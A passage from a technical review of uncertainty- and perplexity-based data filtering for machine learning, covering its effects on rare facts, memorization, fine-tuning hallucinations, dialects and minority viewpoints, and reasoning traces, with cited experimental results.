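Suppose 90% of the relevant pages give the right answer, and a perplexity filter keeps 80% of those but only 20% of the pages with wrong ones. Then r, the fraction of wrong pages kept divided by the fraction of right pages kept, is 0.25. The loss on the right answer falls by only 0.08 nats, because the model would have been mostly right anyway. Now suppose only 30% of pages give the right answer and the rest repeat a popular mistake. A reference model that has learned these proportions will give the right answer a lower probability than the mistake. If the filter keeps 45% of the right pages and 90% of the wrong ones, r is 2 and the loss rises by 0.53 nats. An uncertainty filter therefore tends to help least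 when the data is already reliable, and it can do harm when most pages are wrong.

A filter against high perplexity would first remove text like the random strings and shuffled pages in the junk experiments. For large models with enough training, removing the strings would bring little benefit, and removing the shuffled pages would do harm. A typical perplexity filter keeps about half of the text, but that doesn't seem to be enough to make filtering worthwhile, since the stop-word filter kept about as much and still gave worse results than the full pool.

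The result may carry over less well to filters that remove predictable text, such as the best one on the Pile. Predictable text may be redundant, like the easy images in data pruning. A small share of fluent but wrong pages is a different problem, because more computation would only teach a model the errors more thoroughly. In a brief check on four subjects, Mohri and colleagues found at least ten times as many web pages supporting the right answers as contradicting them, but this is little evidence about subjects where errors are common.

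Ankner and colleagues ran two further tests that provide the most direct evidence on perplexity filters. In the first, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on five times as many tokens, and the gain from filtering fell from 1.51 to 0.84 points on Dolma and from 1.89 to 1.74 on the Pile. In the second, text was scarce, and filtering still helped as long as training needed no more than two passes through the unfiltered data, or four through the filtered half. Both results point in the same direction as Mohri and colleagues' finding, but neither test ran long enough for unfiltered text to do better.

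### Compute, model size and data supply

Model size matters because a small model can't learn every pattern in its data. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that can learn only a limited number of patterns. In one example, the data contains two useful patterns with strengths of 3 and 2 and a junk pattern with a strength of 2.5. A model with room for two patterns learns the strongest two, so it misses the weaker useful pattern unless the junk is filtered out. A model with room for three learns them all, so filtering doesn't help.

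The value of filtering depends on computing power, because a developer who can train on only a small part of the available text might as well pick the best part. Good filters clearly still help at today's scales. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens and found that a filter based on language-model ratings of quality beat random choice on eight tasks. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, filtering raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 63.3 to 66.5 after 1.4 trillion tokens. In that study, the best share of text to keep rose with computing power, from about 3% at 10²⁰ operations to about 30% at 10²³. Neither paper's filter used perplexity. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that filtering too strictly can also harm a GPT-like model, perhaps because a score that tracks quality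 loosely becomes misleading when a filter relies on it too heavily.

The supply of text may matter most. In Mohri and colleagues' experiment, the 1-billion-parameter model overtook RefinedWeb on the 10-billion-token pool after about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and training token. Each of Ankner and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models used more, roughly 10²¹. For English web text, the point at which filtering stops helping may be years away, but a developer with only 10 billion tokens in a less common language or a specialist field could reach it with a modest amount of computation.

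## What happens to rare facts?

Much of what a language model learns from text is rules that apply to new cases, such as how to form a plural. A minor painter's birthplace is different, because nothing else in the data implies it. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) calls the first kind of knowledge transferable rules and the second atomic facts. A model can learn an atomic fact only by memorizing it from a document that states it.

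Suppose a single web page names a painter's home town, and the rest of the page narrows the possibilities to 1,000 towns. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives the right one 1/1,000, a loss of 6.9. This uncertainty is reducible, but only by training on that page, not on more text about painting, and a filter on loss would tend to drop the page. Such facts are also at a disadvantage in ordinary training. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a model can often get a lower loss by predicting something generic than by predicting the true rare name, and that later updates from common text may overwrite the few that a rare fact produces.

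A perplexity filter may keep a long article that contains a rare name, since one name hardly changes the article's perplexity. The rare facts most at risk are those in lists and short reference entries, which pack many facts into few words.

### How recall depends on frequency

A fact can be too rare to learn even if it appears several times. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) tested BERT, an early language model, in a controlled setting and found that its accuracy was about 0.8 on facts that appeared 100 times in training and close to zero on facts that appeared fewer than 15 times. Repeating some facts can also make others harder to learn. When each exception to a general pattern appeared ten times instead of once, BERT learned the exceptions perfectly, but its accuracy on facts that followed the pattern fell to about 0.9. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization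 of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that frequent facts held back the learning of rare ones.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. Software checked the title, authors and other details of each reference and scored its accuracy. For 16 models of known size, this formula explained 60% of the variation in the scores:

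score = σ(α × log P + β × log S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the other three symbols are fitted constants. In a linear version of the fit, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08. Ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family. If the link with publications is causal, removing half the text on a topic should lower the score by only about 0.02, and removing 99% should lower it by about 0.16. But S counts publications rather than training documents, and a model that can choose its own references will probably give the best-known ones.

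The loss can be much more abrupt. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. A model memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up less than a critical share of the mixture, however long it trained, but learned them quickly above that share. The paper's explanation is that a model with limited capacity uses it where it lowers the total loss most, and below the critical share that is on the web text. A filter that pushes a fact-rich source from just above the critical share to just below it could therefore eliminate nearly everything the model would have learned from that source.

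The largest models may have more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models had stored facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from the most-viewed fifth, but had more trouble recalling the rare ones. Developers usually keep Wikipedia and often train on it several times, though, so this result is weak evidence about facts that appear only on pages a filter might drop.

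### Why rare examples are worth memorizing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model often has to memorize odd examples to get close to the lowest possible error, although machine learning has traditionally viewed this as a form of overfitting. The theory treats data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, and a model may be unable to predict the right label for a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it.

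In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of them make up about 1/n of all cases and will probably come up again when the model is used, while others are so rare that they probably won't. A single example isn't enough to tell which kind it came from.

Suppose a training set of 1,000 images has 100 that are each the only example of their subpopulation. Half of these subpopulations each make up one in 1,000 images in the world, and the other half each make up one in a million. A model that memorizes all 100 labels can correctly label about 5% more of all new images (50 × 1/1,000). Nearly all of this gain comes from the first 50, but memorizing the other 50 does no harm. A filter that drops all 100 as too surprising loses the whole 5%.

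Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each single example that a model gets wrong:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set. Feldman considers 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a model that only guesses the labels of those single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. The theorem applies to any learning procedure, including one that filters its data first.

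Wrong labels weaken this argument less than one might expect. If a mislabelled example resembles many others, their labels reveal the mistake, and memorizing the wrong label can do harm. If an example resembles no others, its label is the best guess available, as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. By this reasoning, a filter can safely remove a surprising label only where similar examples contradict it.

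Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real networks. They measured how much a network's answer for an example depends on having trained on that example:

memorization = p(right label, example included) − p(right label, example left out)

To estimate this, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images. On ImageNet, about 32% of the images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. Removing the memorized images lowered accuracy more even though they included mislabelled images as well as unusual ones.

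Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorized training image made the network more accurate on a particular test image. In CIFAR-100, 888 of the 10,000 test images depended on at least one such training image, 774 of them on just one. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, so most of this loss would be easy to miss in an average. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which exaggerates the benefit of memorization, but over 80% of the pairs were weaker and usually showed separate, similar-looking scenes.

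*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the same definition to text. Pages that followed a template and had many near-copies generally had low memorization scores, because a model could predict one page from the others. Memorization peaked for text of medium difficulty rather than the hardest text. Dropping only the highest-loss text may therefore remove few facts that a model would have learned. However, accuracy on similar cases may understate the value of rare examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing them also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features.

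### When pruning helps a small model remember more

Feldman's theorem sets no limit on how much a model can memorize, but real models have limited capacity. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate of about two bits of knowledge per parameter, which would give a model with 110 million parameters room for 220 million bits. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely towns takes about 10 bits, so the model could store about 22 million such facts. If the data contains 50 million of them and the model spreads its capacity evenly, each fact gets 4.4 bits. That narrows 1,000 towns to about 47, so most of the model's answers will be wrong.

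In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show that a model stores fewer facts than it has room for whenever its training data contains more factual information than it can hold. The shortfall is larger when some facts are much more frequent than others. To address this, they select data using only the training loss, aiming to reduce the number of facts and even out their frequencies. A 110-million-parameter model trained this way on Wikipedia memorized 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as one trained in the standard way, and as many as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the data. The paper reports no harm to general language ability.

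This is good evidence that pruning by loss can improve factual recall, but besides dropping high-loss text, the method puts more emphasis on rare facts that the model can learn. A perplexity threshold would treat those facts like any other surprising text. A count of the facts learned also doesn't show which ones the model no longer learned. The benefit should shrink as models grow and have room for more facts, which would fit with Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models did best on unfiltered text.

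### Questions from rejected documents

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a test from web pages that a standard quality filter rejects. They ran the DCLM quality classifier over a web corpus, took the low-scoring part, and used language models to find pages that disagreed about the same fact. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. From 4,127 disagreements they generated 8,254 questions, of which 1,094 remained after checks by software and people and the removal of duplicates. The test, called ElephantBench, measures whether a model can recall both accounts without looking anything up:

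| Model | Both accounts | One account | Neither, or an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 397B parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The rejected pages contain facts that hold up when checked, and small models don't know most of them. The best of the 32 models nearly always gave at least one of the two accounts, but for 206 questions no model gave both. Whether models gave both seemed to depend most on how many pages supported the less common account. When that number was one standard deviation higher, the share of questions where models gave both accounts was 15 percentage points higher.

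ElephantBench can't show that filtering caused these gaps. Developers generally don't disclose their training data, so Pan and colleagues counted supporting pages in their own corpus. They also kept a question only if authoritative sources outside the rejected pages, such as Wikipedia, supported each answer. A model could therefore have learned both accounts from text that passed the filter. The filter was a quality classifier, not an uncertainty filter. Some of the missing accounts may be mistakes that a filter was right to remove. A direct test would be to train one model on filtered text and another on a random sample of the same size, then compare their answers to these questions.

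### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

The case for filtering is stronger in fine-tuning. By then a model has learned most of its facts, and learning new ones can damage its grasp of the old. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S model and questions about people, places and works. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts and sorted the facts into four groups:

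- **HighlyKnown:** the model's top answer was always right.
- **MaybeKnown:** its top answer was sometimes right.
- **WeaklyKnown:** its top answer was never right, but some randomly sampled answers were.
- **Unknown:** none of its answers was right.

This score uses the reference answer, so it can't distinguish missing knowledge from a faulty question. For example, one of the Unknown questions is "Where is Benedict located?" The expected answer is Hubbard County, but several American towns have that name.

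Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. It learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it got more questions wrong about facts outside the training set, and a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the whole training set made up of Known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same for Unknown examples. If half the set is Unknown, the formula gives about 41% when the model has learned only the Known half and about 36% when it has learned everything.

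Removing the Unknown facts largely prevented this decline in long training runs. It made almost no difference when training stopped early, at the best validation score, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. The researchers also trained on one group at a time:

| Training data | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, long training |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
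| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

A filter that keeps only the facts a model is surest of would be too strict. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave better results, mainly because the model improved on test questions it had previously answered correctly only some of the time. With early stopping, the unfiltered natural mixture did about as well as the best single group.

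These scores measure how well the model uses what it already knew. They exclude the new facts it learned in training, which are the main loss when Unknown examples are removed.

### Keeping both old and new facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured both sides. They interpret the extra wrong answers as forgetting, since the model had answered the same questions correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. The results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, were:

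| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| All facts, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All facts, with self-distillation | Over 93% | About 91% |

The filter, shown in the second row, protects the old facts best but loses all 8,000 new ones. Changing only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, has much the same effect without removing any data.

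Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while keeping nearly all of its old ones. The model first trains on the known facts for one epoch, and the researchers save a frozen copy. Training then continues on all the facts, with a penalty that grows as the model's predictions move away from the copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts as in ordinary training, and its accuracy on old facts fell about 2 percentage points from its peak instead of about 15.

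Kaplan and colleagues also found that some unknown facts do little harm. They taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. At a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, but the codes never lowered it by more than 4. The model represents similar names similarly, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. A filter that removes whatever the model doesn't know would discard both sets, although only the realistic names do much damage.

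The remedies also reduced forgetting in training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 when only the attention layers changed. Self-distillation raised the model's score for following instructions from 50.5% to 52.3%, while changing only the attention layers lowered it to 47.2%. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. Some of the forgotten facts may still have been stored but harder to recall. Self-distillation can protect only facts the model has already learned, so it can't replace those that a filter removed from the pretraining data.

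## Which groups and viewpoints are removed?

Uncertainty filters can remove a disproportionate share of some groups of examples, such as texts in one dialect or photographs of one kind of animal. A model trained on few examples from a group usually predicts that group less well, so the group's uncertainty scores tend to be higher, and a single threshold for all the data removes a larger share of it.

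A small difference in scores matters more when the filter is stricter. Suppose the average loss is 3.0 for most documents and 3.3 for documents in a minority dialect, and losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A filter that removes documents with a loss above 3.5 keeps 84% of the majority's documents and 66% of the minority's, so a dialect document is about four-fifths as likely to be kept as a majority one. If the cutoff is 2.5, the filter keeps 16% and 5%, and a dialect document is only about a third as likely to be kept.

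### Do small classes get higher scores?

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026) measured this link in biological data. It trained a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, to predict which of 27 proteins bind to a piece of RNA. The rarest protein had 148 training sequences and the most common had 7,354. The network predicts many times, drawing new weights from those ranges each time, and the standard deviation of its predictions is the uncertainty score.

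The median uncertainty score was 0.22 for the rarest protein and zero for the most common. Across all 27, the rank correlation between class size and median uncertainty was −0.59, where −1 would mean that every larger class had a lower score. When Saran and colleagues kept only predictions with a score below 0.1, they retained 57% of the true examples of the five rarest proteins and 68% of those of the five most common. The loss of coverage was modest, and no protein disappeared entirely. Because they filtered a finished model's predictions rather than its training data, the experiment doesn't show what a model trained on the filtered data would learn.

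Whether a model is more uncertain about a rare group also depends on how the uncertainty is computed. In another experiment, cutting the training examples for one type of blood cell from 2,673 to 587 raised a Bayesian network's uncertainty about that type about 50-fold, while the disagreement among ten separately trained networks roughly doubled. A third method, which switches off random parts of a single network, showed no change. On a smaller protein dataset, the ten networks became more confident about every class when the data became unbalanced, including the class that was now relatively rare.

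### How pruning deletes whole classes

The clearest controlled evidence of lost groups involves a score called Dynamic Uncertainty, which He, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*. They record the probability that a network gives to an image's label after each epoch and compute the standard deviation over every window of ten successive epochs:

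window uncertainty = √[Σ (p(label) − window average)² / (10 − 1)]

An image's score is the average over all windows. It resembles the variability measure in dataset cartography but measures only short-term changes. If the probability climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over 300 epochs, its standard deviation is 0.23 over the whole run but only about 0.008 within a window.

Unlike a perplexity filter, this method keeps the examples with the highest uncertainty. It drops images the network classifies correctly throughout training, along with many it never learns, which are often mislabeled. On ImageNet, He and colleagues discarded a quarter of the images and got 79.54% accuracy, compared with 79.58% using all of them.

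In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) examined how pruning affects individual classes. On CIFAR-100, Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy of the pruning methods they compared, but very low accuracy on its worst class. When only 10% of the data was kept, it removed some classes entirely. At low keep rates, it tended to remove the most images from classes on which the network had low accuracy even when trained on all the data. This makes sense given the formula, because if the network never learns an image, the probability it assigns to the correct class stays low, and so the image's score is low too.

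Such a loss barely changes average accuracy. With the full dataset, the network correctly classified 35.8% of test images in its worst class. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so if accuracy on that class fell to zero, the average would drop by only 0.36 percentage points.

The classes in this experiment are equal in size, so it shows the loss of hard classes rather than small ones. A small group could also be lost if having few examples makes it hard to learn.

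### Why the mix of classes matters

Vysogorets and colleagues use two classes of points on a number line to explain the problem. The easy class has an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier sets a threshold t and assigns every point above it to the hard class.

If the two classes are equally common, a threshold of −0.17 gives the fewest errors overall. It misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. The threshold that is best for the worse-off class is

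t = (μ₀σ₁ + μ₁σ₀) / (σ₀ + σ₁)

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the easy class, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the hard class. Here it is (−1 + 0.5) / 1.5, or −0.33, and the error is 9.1% for both classes. The average error rises only from 8.5% to 9.1%.

Ordinary training reaches this fairer threshold if the class sizes have the ratio σ₀ to σ₁, here one easy example for every two hard ones. To halve the dataset, you would keep a random third of the easy class and a random two-thirds of the hard class.

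The choice within each class has to be random. A rule that removes every point close to its own class average also takes more from the easy class, whose points are bunched together, but it doesn't change the best threshold. The points that determine the threshold lie between the two averages and keep their original proportions.

For real images, Vysogorets and colleagues replace the standard deviations with error rates, which they measure on a validation set after a short training run:

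keep rate for a class = overall keep rate × (error on that class / average error)

With two equally large classes, errors of 10% and 40%, and an overall keep rate of 50%, the class quotas are 20% and 80%. If a quota comes out above 100%, the method keeps the whole class and divides the surplus among the others. The results for half of CIFAR-100 were:

| Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
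|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 70.0% | 35.8% |
| Random half | 64.8% | 30.1% |
| Half with the largest gradients (GraNd) | 58.5% | 31.7% |
| Half that the network forgot most often | 65.2% | 34.0% |
| Half chosen by class quotas | 63.7% | 45.3% |

Compared with the random half, the quotas lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points and raised accuracy on the worst class by 15.2 points. But they require someone to define the classes and label a validation set, and web text rarely has labels for dialect or social group.

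### When pruning is gentle

Pruning can even improve accuracy on weak classes when most of the data is kept. Vysogorets and colleagues cite *Classification Bias on a Data Diet*, in which Pote and colleagues (2023) pruned by EL2N and kept 80 to 90% of the data. Classes with poor accuracy did better than with the full dataset. EL2N pruning drops easy images, so easy classes probably lost the most images.

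The GraNd results in *DRoP* follow the same pattern. Keeping 80% of CIFAR-100 raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 39.0%, but keeping 30% lowered it to 12.3%, about half the accuracy reached with a random 30%.

Sorscher and colleagues also found little harm when they kept 80% of ImageNet. They pruned the dataset using three different scores and compared accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes before and after. Accuracy hardly changed for most classes, and it fell slightly more for those that had been hardest to begin with.

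This mild result is probably partly due to a safeguard meant to limit the class imbalance that pruning caused. Every class in the ImageNet experiments kept at least half the images it would have had if all classes had been pruned equally. At a keep rate of 80%, that is at least 40% of the class's original images. Pruning gave worse overall results without this minimum.

### Easy examples and minority groups

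The pruning methods that helped weak classes kept hard examples, whereas a filter that drops high-loss data removes them. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. One of their ten datasets was Waterbirds, where 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A network can do well by relying mostly on the background, but then it fails on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. These minority images tend to get high EL2N and entropy scores.

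The researchers kept 40% of each dataset, balanced the classes as far as the data allowed, and measured accuracy on whichever group the model handled worst. These are four of their results with EL2N:

| Dataset | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| CivilComments (toxicity of online comments) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
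| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Keeping the easiest examples was worse than random choice on nine of the ten datasets. CelebA was a large exception, so the effect isn't universal. In some cases pruning also lowered average accuracy by 10 points or more, so not all of the damage was specific to a minority group.

Keeping the hardest examples worked better than random choice on six image datasets, but worse on the two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Reversing a filter so that it keeps the hardest examples may therefore not protect minority groups in text.

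Keeping equal numbers of images from each group doesn't guarantee that the worst-off group is protected. When Dharmasiri and colleagues drew small, balanced subsets, the worst-off group's accuracy was no higher with the hardest images from each group than with random ones. Smaller random subsets of Waterbirds also substantially lowered the worst-off group's accuracy, while average accuracy stayed high. Because some of the loss comes from having less data, a fair test of a filter has to compare each group's accuracy with its accuracy under a matched random baseline.

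Removing data can also help minority groups. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, find the training examples that drive a model's failures on such groups and remove a small number of them. They choose examples by their effect on the groups, which an uncertainty score doesn't measure.

### Dialects and social groups

Most of the evidence on language concerns filters that don't use perplexity. *AboutMe* (2024) recounts an early finding by Gururangan and colleagues (2022), who ran articles from American high-school newspapers through the quality classifier used to filter GPT-3's training data. The classifier was more likely to rate articles from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas as high quality.

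*AboutMe* compared how filters score websites whose owners describe themselves differently. Quality filters and filters for English text favoured some social roles and places over others, partly because a filter that favours certain topics also favours the people who write about them. Which roles and places were favoured varied with how each filter worked and which texts its makers had chosen as examples of quality.

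Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that the list of banned words used to clean C4, a large web corpus, disproportionately removed African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. Document counts with and without the list, reported in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), imply that it removed about 37% of the documents that a classifier had identified as African American Language, compared with about 8% of all documents. Sentences that leave out "is", as in "he running", were the most common feature of the dialect before the list was applied and far less prominent in the text that remained.

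Some of that removal was intended, since the list took out many texts that annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped. But a word list also removes ordinary speech that uses the same words as an insult.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters on web pages, comparing African American Language with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave lower average scores to the texts in African American Language. The filters included classifiers, n-gram perplexity filters and ratings by language models, so the result is not limited to perplexity. Because the study compared average scores, it does not show how many documents each filter would remove.

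Another problem is that the filter test relied on a classifier originally developed on tweets to identify the dialect. It used pages to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. When three native speakers checked a sample of C4 texts, they found features of the dialect in only 31% of those with probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. If the pages in the filter test were similar, some of their low scores were justified.

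The best evidence on perplexity filtering is still the design of CCNet, which sets a separate threshold for each language. These thresholds work like class quotas, but they protect only groups that somebody has identified. A dialect shares its language's threshold, so text in that dialect is more likely to be removed if the reference model learned mostly from Wikipedia.

It is less clear how much this harms the finished model, because Deas and colleagues studied the data but didn't train models on it. They also point out that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter, since transcripts of natural speech, which most of the filters favoured over lyrics and tweets, are scarce online.

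### Opinions and preferences

Viewpoints appear in labels as well as in texts. People may disagree about whether a joke is sexist, or which of two chatbot replies is better, without anyone making a mistake. A model that has learned how people's answers are split will be most uncertain about the questions people disagree about most.

Suppose ten people answer each of 100 questions. They all agree on 60 questions, split nine to one on 30, and split six to four on the last 10. That makes 1,000 answers, of which 70 are minority answers. Two filters would treat them quite differently:

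- **An entropy filter** that drops the 10 most uncertain questions removes 10% of the answers but 40 of the 70 minority answers. The most contested subjects disappear.
- **A loss filter** that drops the 30 most surprising answers removes only 3% of the data, but it takes the lone dissenter from every nine-to-one question. Ninety questions now look unanimous.

Neither filter needs information about the people who answered. If the dissenters come mostly from one community, filtering makes that community's views rarer in the data, even though nobody selected by community.

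The same thing can happen when developers train a chatbot on preferences. A common method gives each reply a reward r and models the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B as

p(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If a filter removes everyone who chose B, the best-fitting difference is infinite, so training keeps raising A's reward relative to B's. If the filter drops the whole pair instead, the difference depends on what the model learned from other, less contested pairs.

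There are reasonable arguments for dropping such pairs. Two replies of nearly equal quality teach a model little about what makes a reply good. Some disagreement also comes from careless clicks or vague instructions, and removing it should make training more reliable. A model may also be too weak to learn from a difficult pair, in which case the pair only adds noise.

*Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* offers some support from a related task. It pruned a sexism-detection dataset using two scores, EL2N and PVI, where PVI measures how much a text helps a model predict its label. Pruning could significantly improve performance. Part of the gain may well have come from removing errors, because poor annotation is a known problem in datasets of harmful language.

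A filter can improve a model's average performance and still remove a minority view. Suppose 10% of preference labels are mistakes and another 10% are sincere minority preferences. A loss filter tends to remove both. If the test measures how well the model predicts which reply most people prefer, removing the mistakes raises the score, and removing the sincere preferences may too.

Asking the same people to judge each pair again would help separate mistakes from settled opinions, because only the mistakes are likely to change. Most preference datasets can't support this check if they hold only one judgment per pair.

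The group results above can't show whether filtering makes a model reflect some annotators' judgments less accurately than others', because CivilComments groups comments by what they mention, not by who labeled them. Testing this would require a dataset that records who gave each label, and a comparison of how well the filtered model and its matched random baseline predict the labels from each group of annotators.

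## Is unusual or difficult reasoning lost?

An annotator can label a dialect or a class of images, but nobody labels proofs as original or routine. To find out whether a filter removes unusual reasoning, researchers have to measure something close to it:

| What they measure | Score | What else can cause the same score |
|---|---|---|
| How improbable a solution is | Perplexity under the reference model | Mistakes, odd notation |
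| How rarely a model solves a problem | Share of attempts that succeed | A wrong reference answer, a badly worded question |
| How open a step in the reasoning is | Entropy of the next token | A choice between synonyms |

A solution that a model finds improbable may be wrong, badly written or new, and its perplexity alone can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a routine proof of 500 tokens has an average loss of 0.6. If ten of those tokens express a new idea and have a loss of 5 each, the average rises to 0.69. If the proof is routine but its notation is unfamiliar, so that every token's loss is 0.2 higher, the average is 0.8. A filter that removes proofs with an average loss above 0.75 would keep the proof with the new idea and remove the one with unfamiliar notation. Original reasoning is most at risk when the model assigns low probability to tokens throughout the solution.

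### Filtering reasoning traces in biology

Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, provide good evidence that filtering can help. Their task was to predict what happens to one gene's activity when experimenters suppress another gene: it rises, falls or stays the same. Laboratory answers are expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 48,000 reasoning traces, which are written-out chains of steps ending in a prediction. For each question, the model wrote one main trace and eight more with some randomness. The score combines disagreement with perplexity:

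uncertainty = 2 × (average dissimilarity of the eight traces to the main one) × (perplexity of the main one)

The filter kept the least uncertain traces within each of the three classes. Keeping 10% raised the share of correct predictions from 0.42 to 0.45, and keeping 1% raised it to 0.49. With the 1% filter, the F1 score for "rises" went from 0.12 to 0.30 and for "falls" from 0.14 to 0.21, although these are the two rare outcomes. The researchers then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-32B:

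| Training data | Accuracy | F1, "rises" | F1, "falls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| All synthetic traces | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Random 10% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Least uncertain 10% | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Traces checked against laboratory results | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Filtering didn't hurt the rare outcomes, which suggests that models aren't always least certain about whatever is rare. The quota for each class doesn't fully explain this result. In a separate comparison that started from an accuracy of 0.22, a single cut across all traces gave the rare outcomes the same F1 scores as the quotas did. The F1 score for the common outcome, "stays the same", fell from 0.31 to 0.12, and overall accuracy fell to 0.16, compared with 0.25 under the quotas.

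A better explanation is that Gemini overpredicted the rare outcomes. The precision and recall figures imply that it predicted "falls" about eight times as often as it occurred, and "rises" about four times as often. Most of those predictions were wrong, so the filter had many bad traces to remove.

The gain for rare outcomes also depended on which model wrote the traces. When Qwen3-32B wrote them, keeping the least uncertain 10% of traces slightly lowered the F1 score for both rare outcomes.

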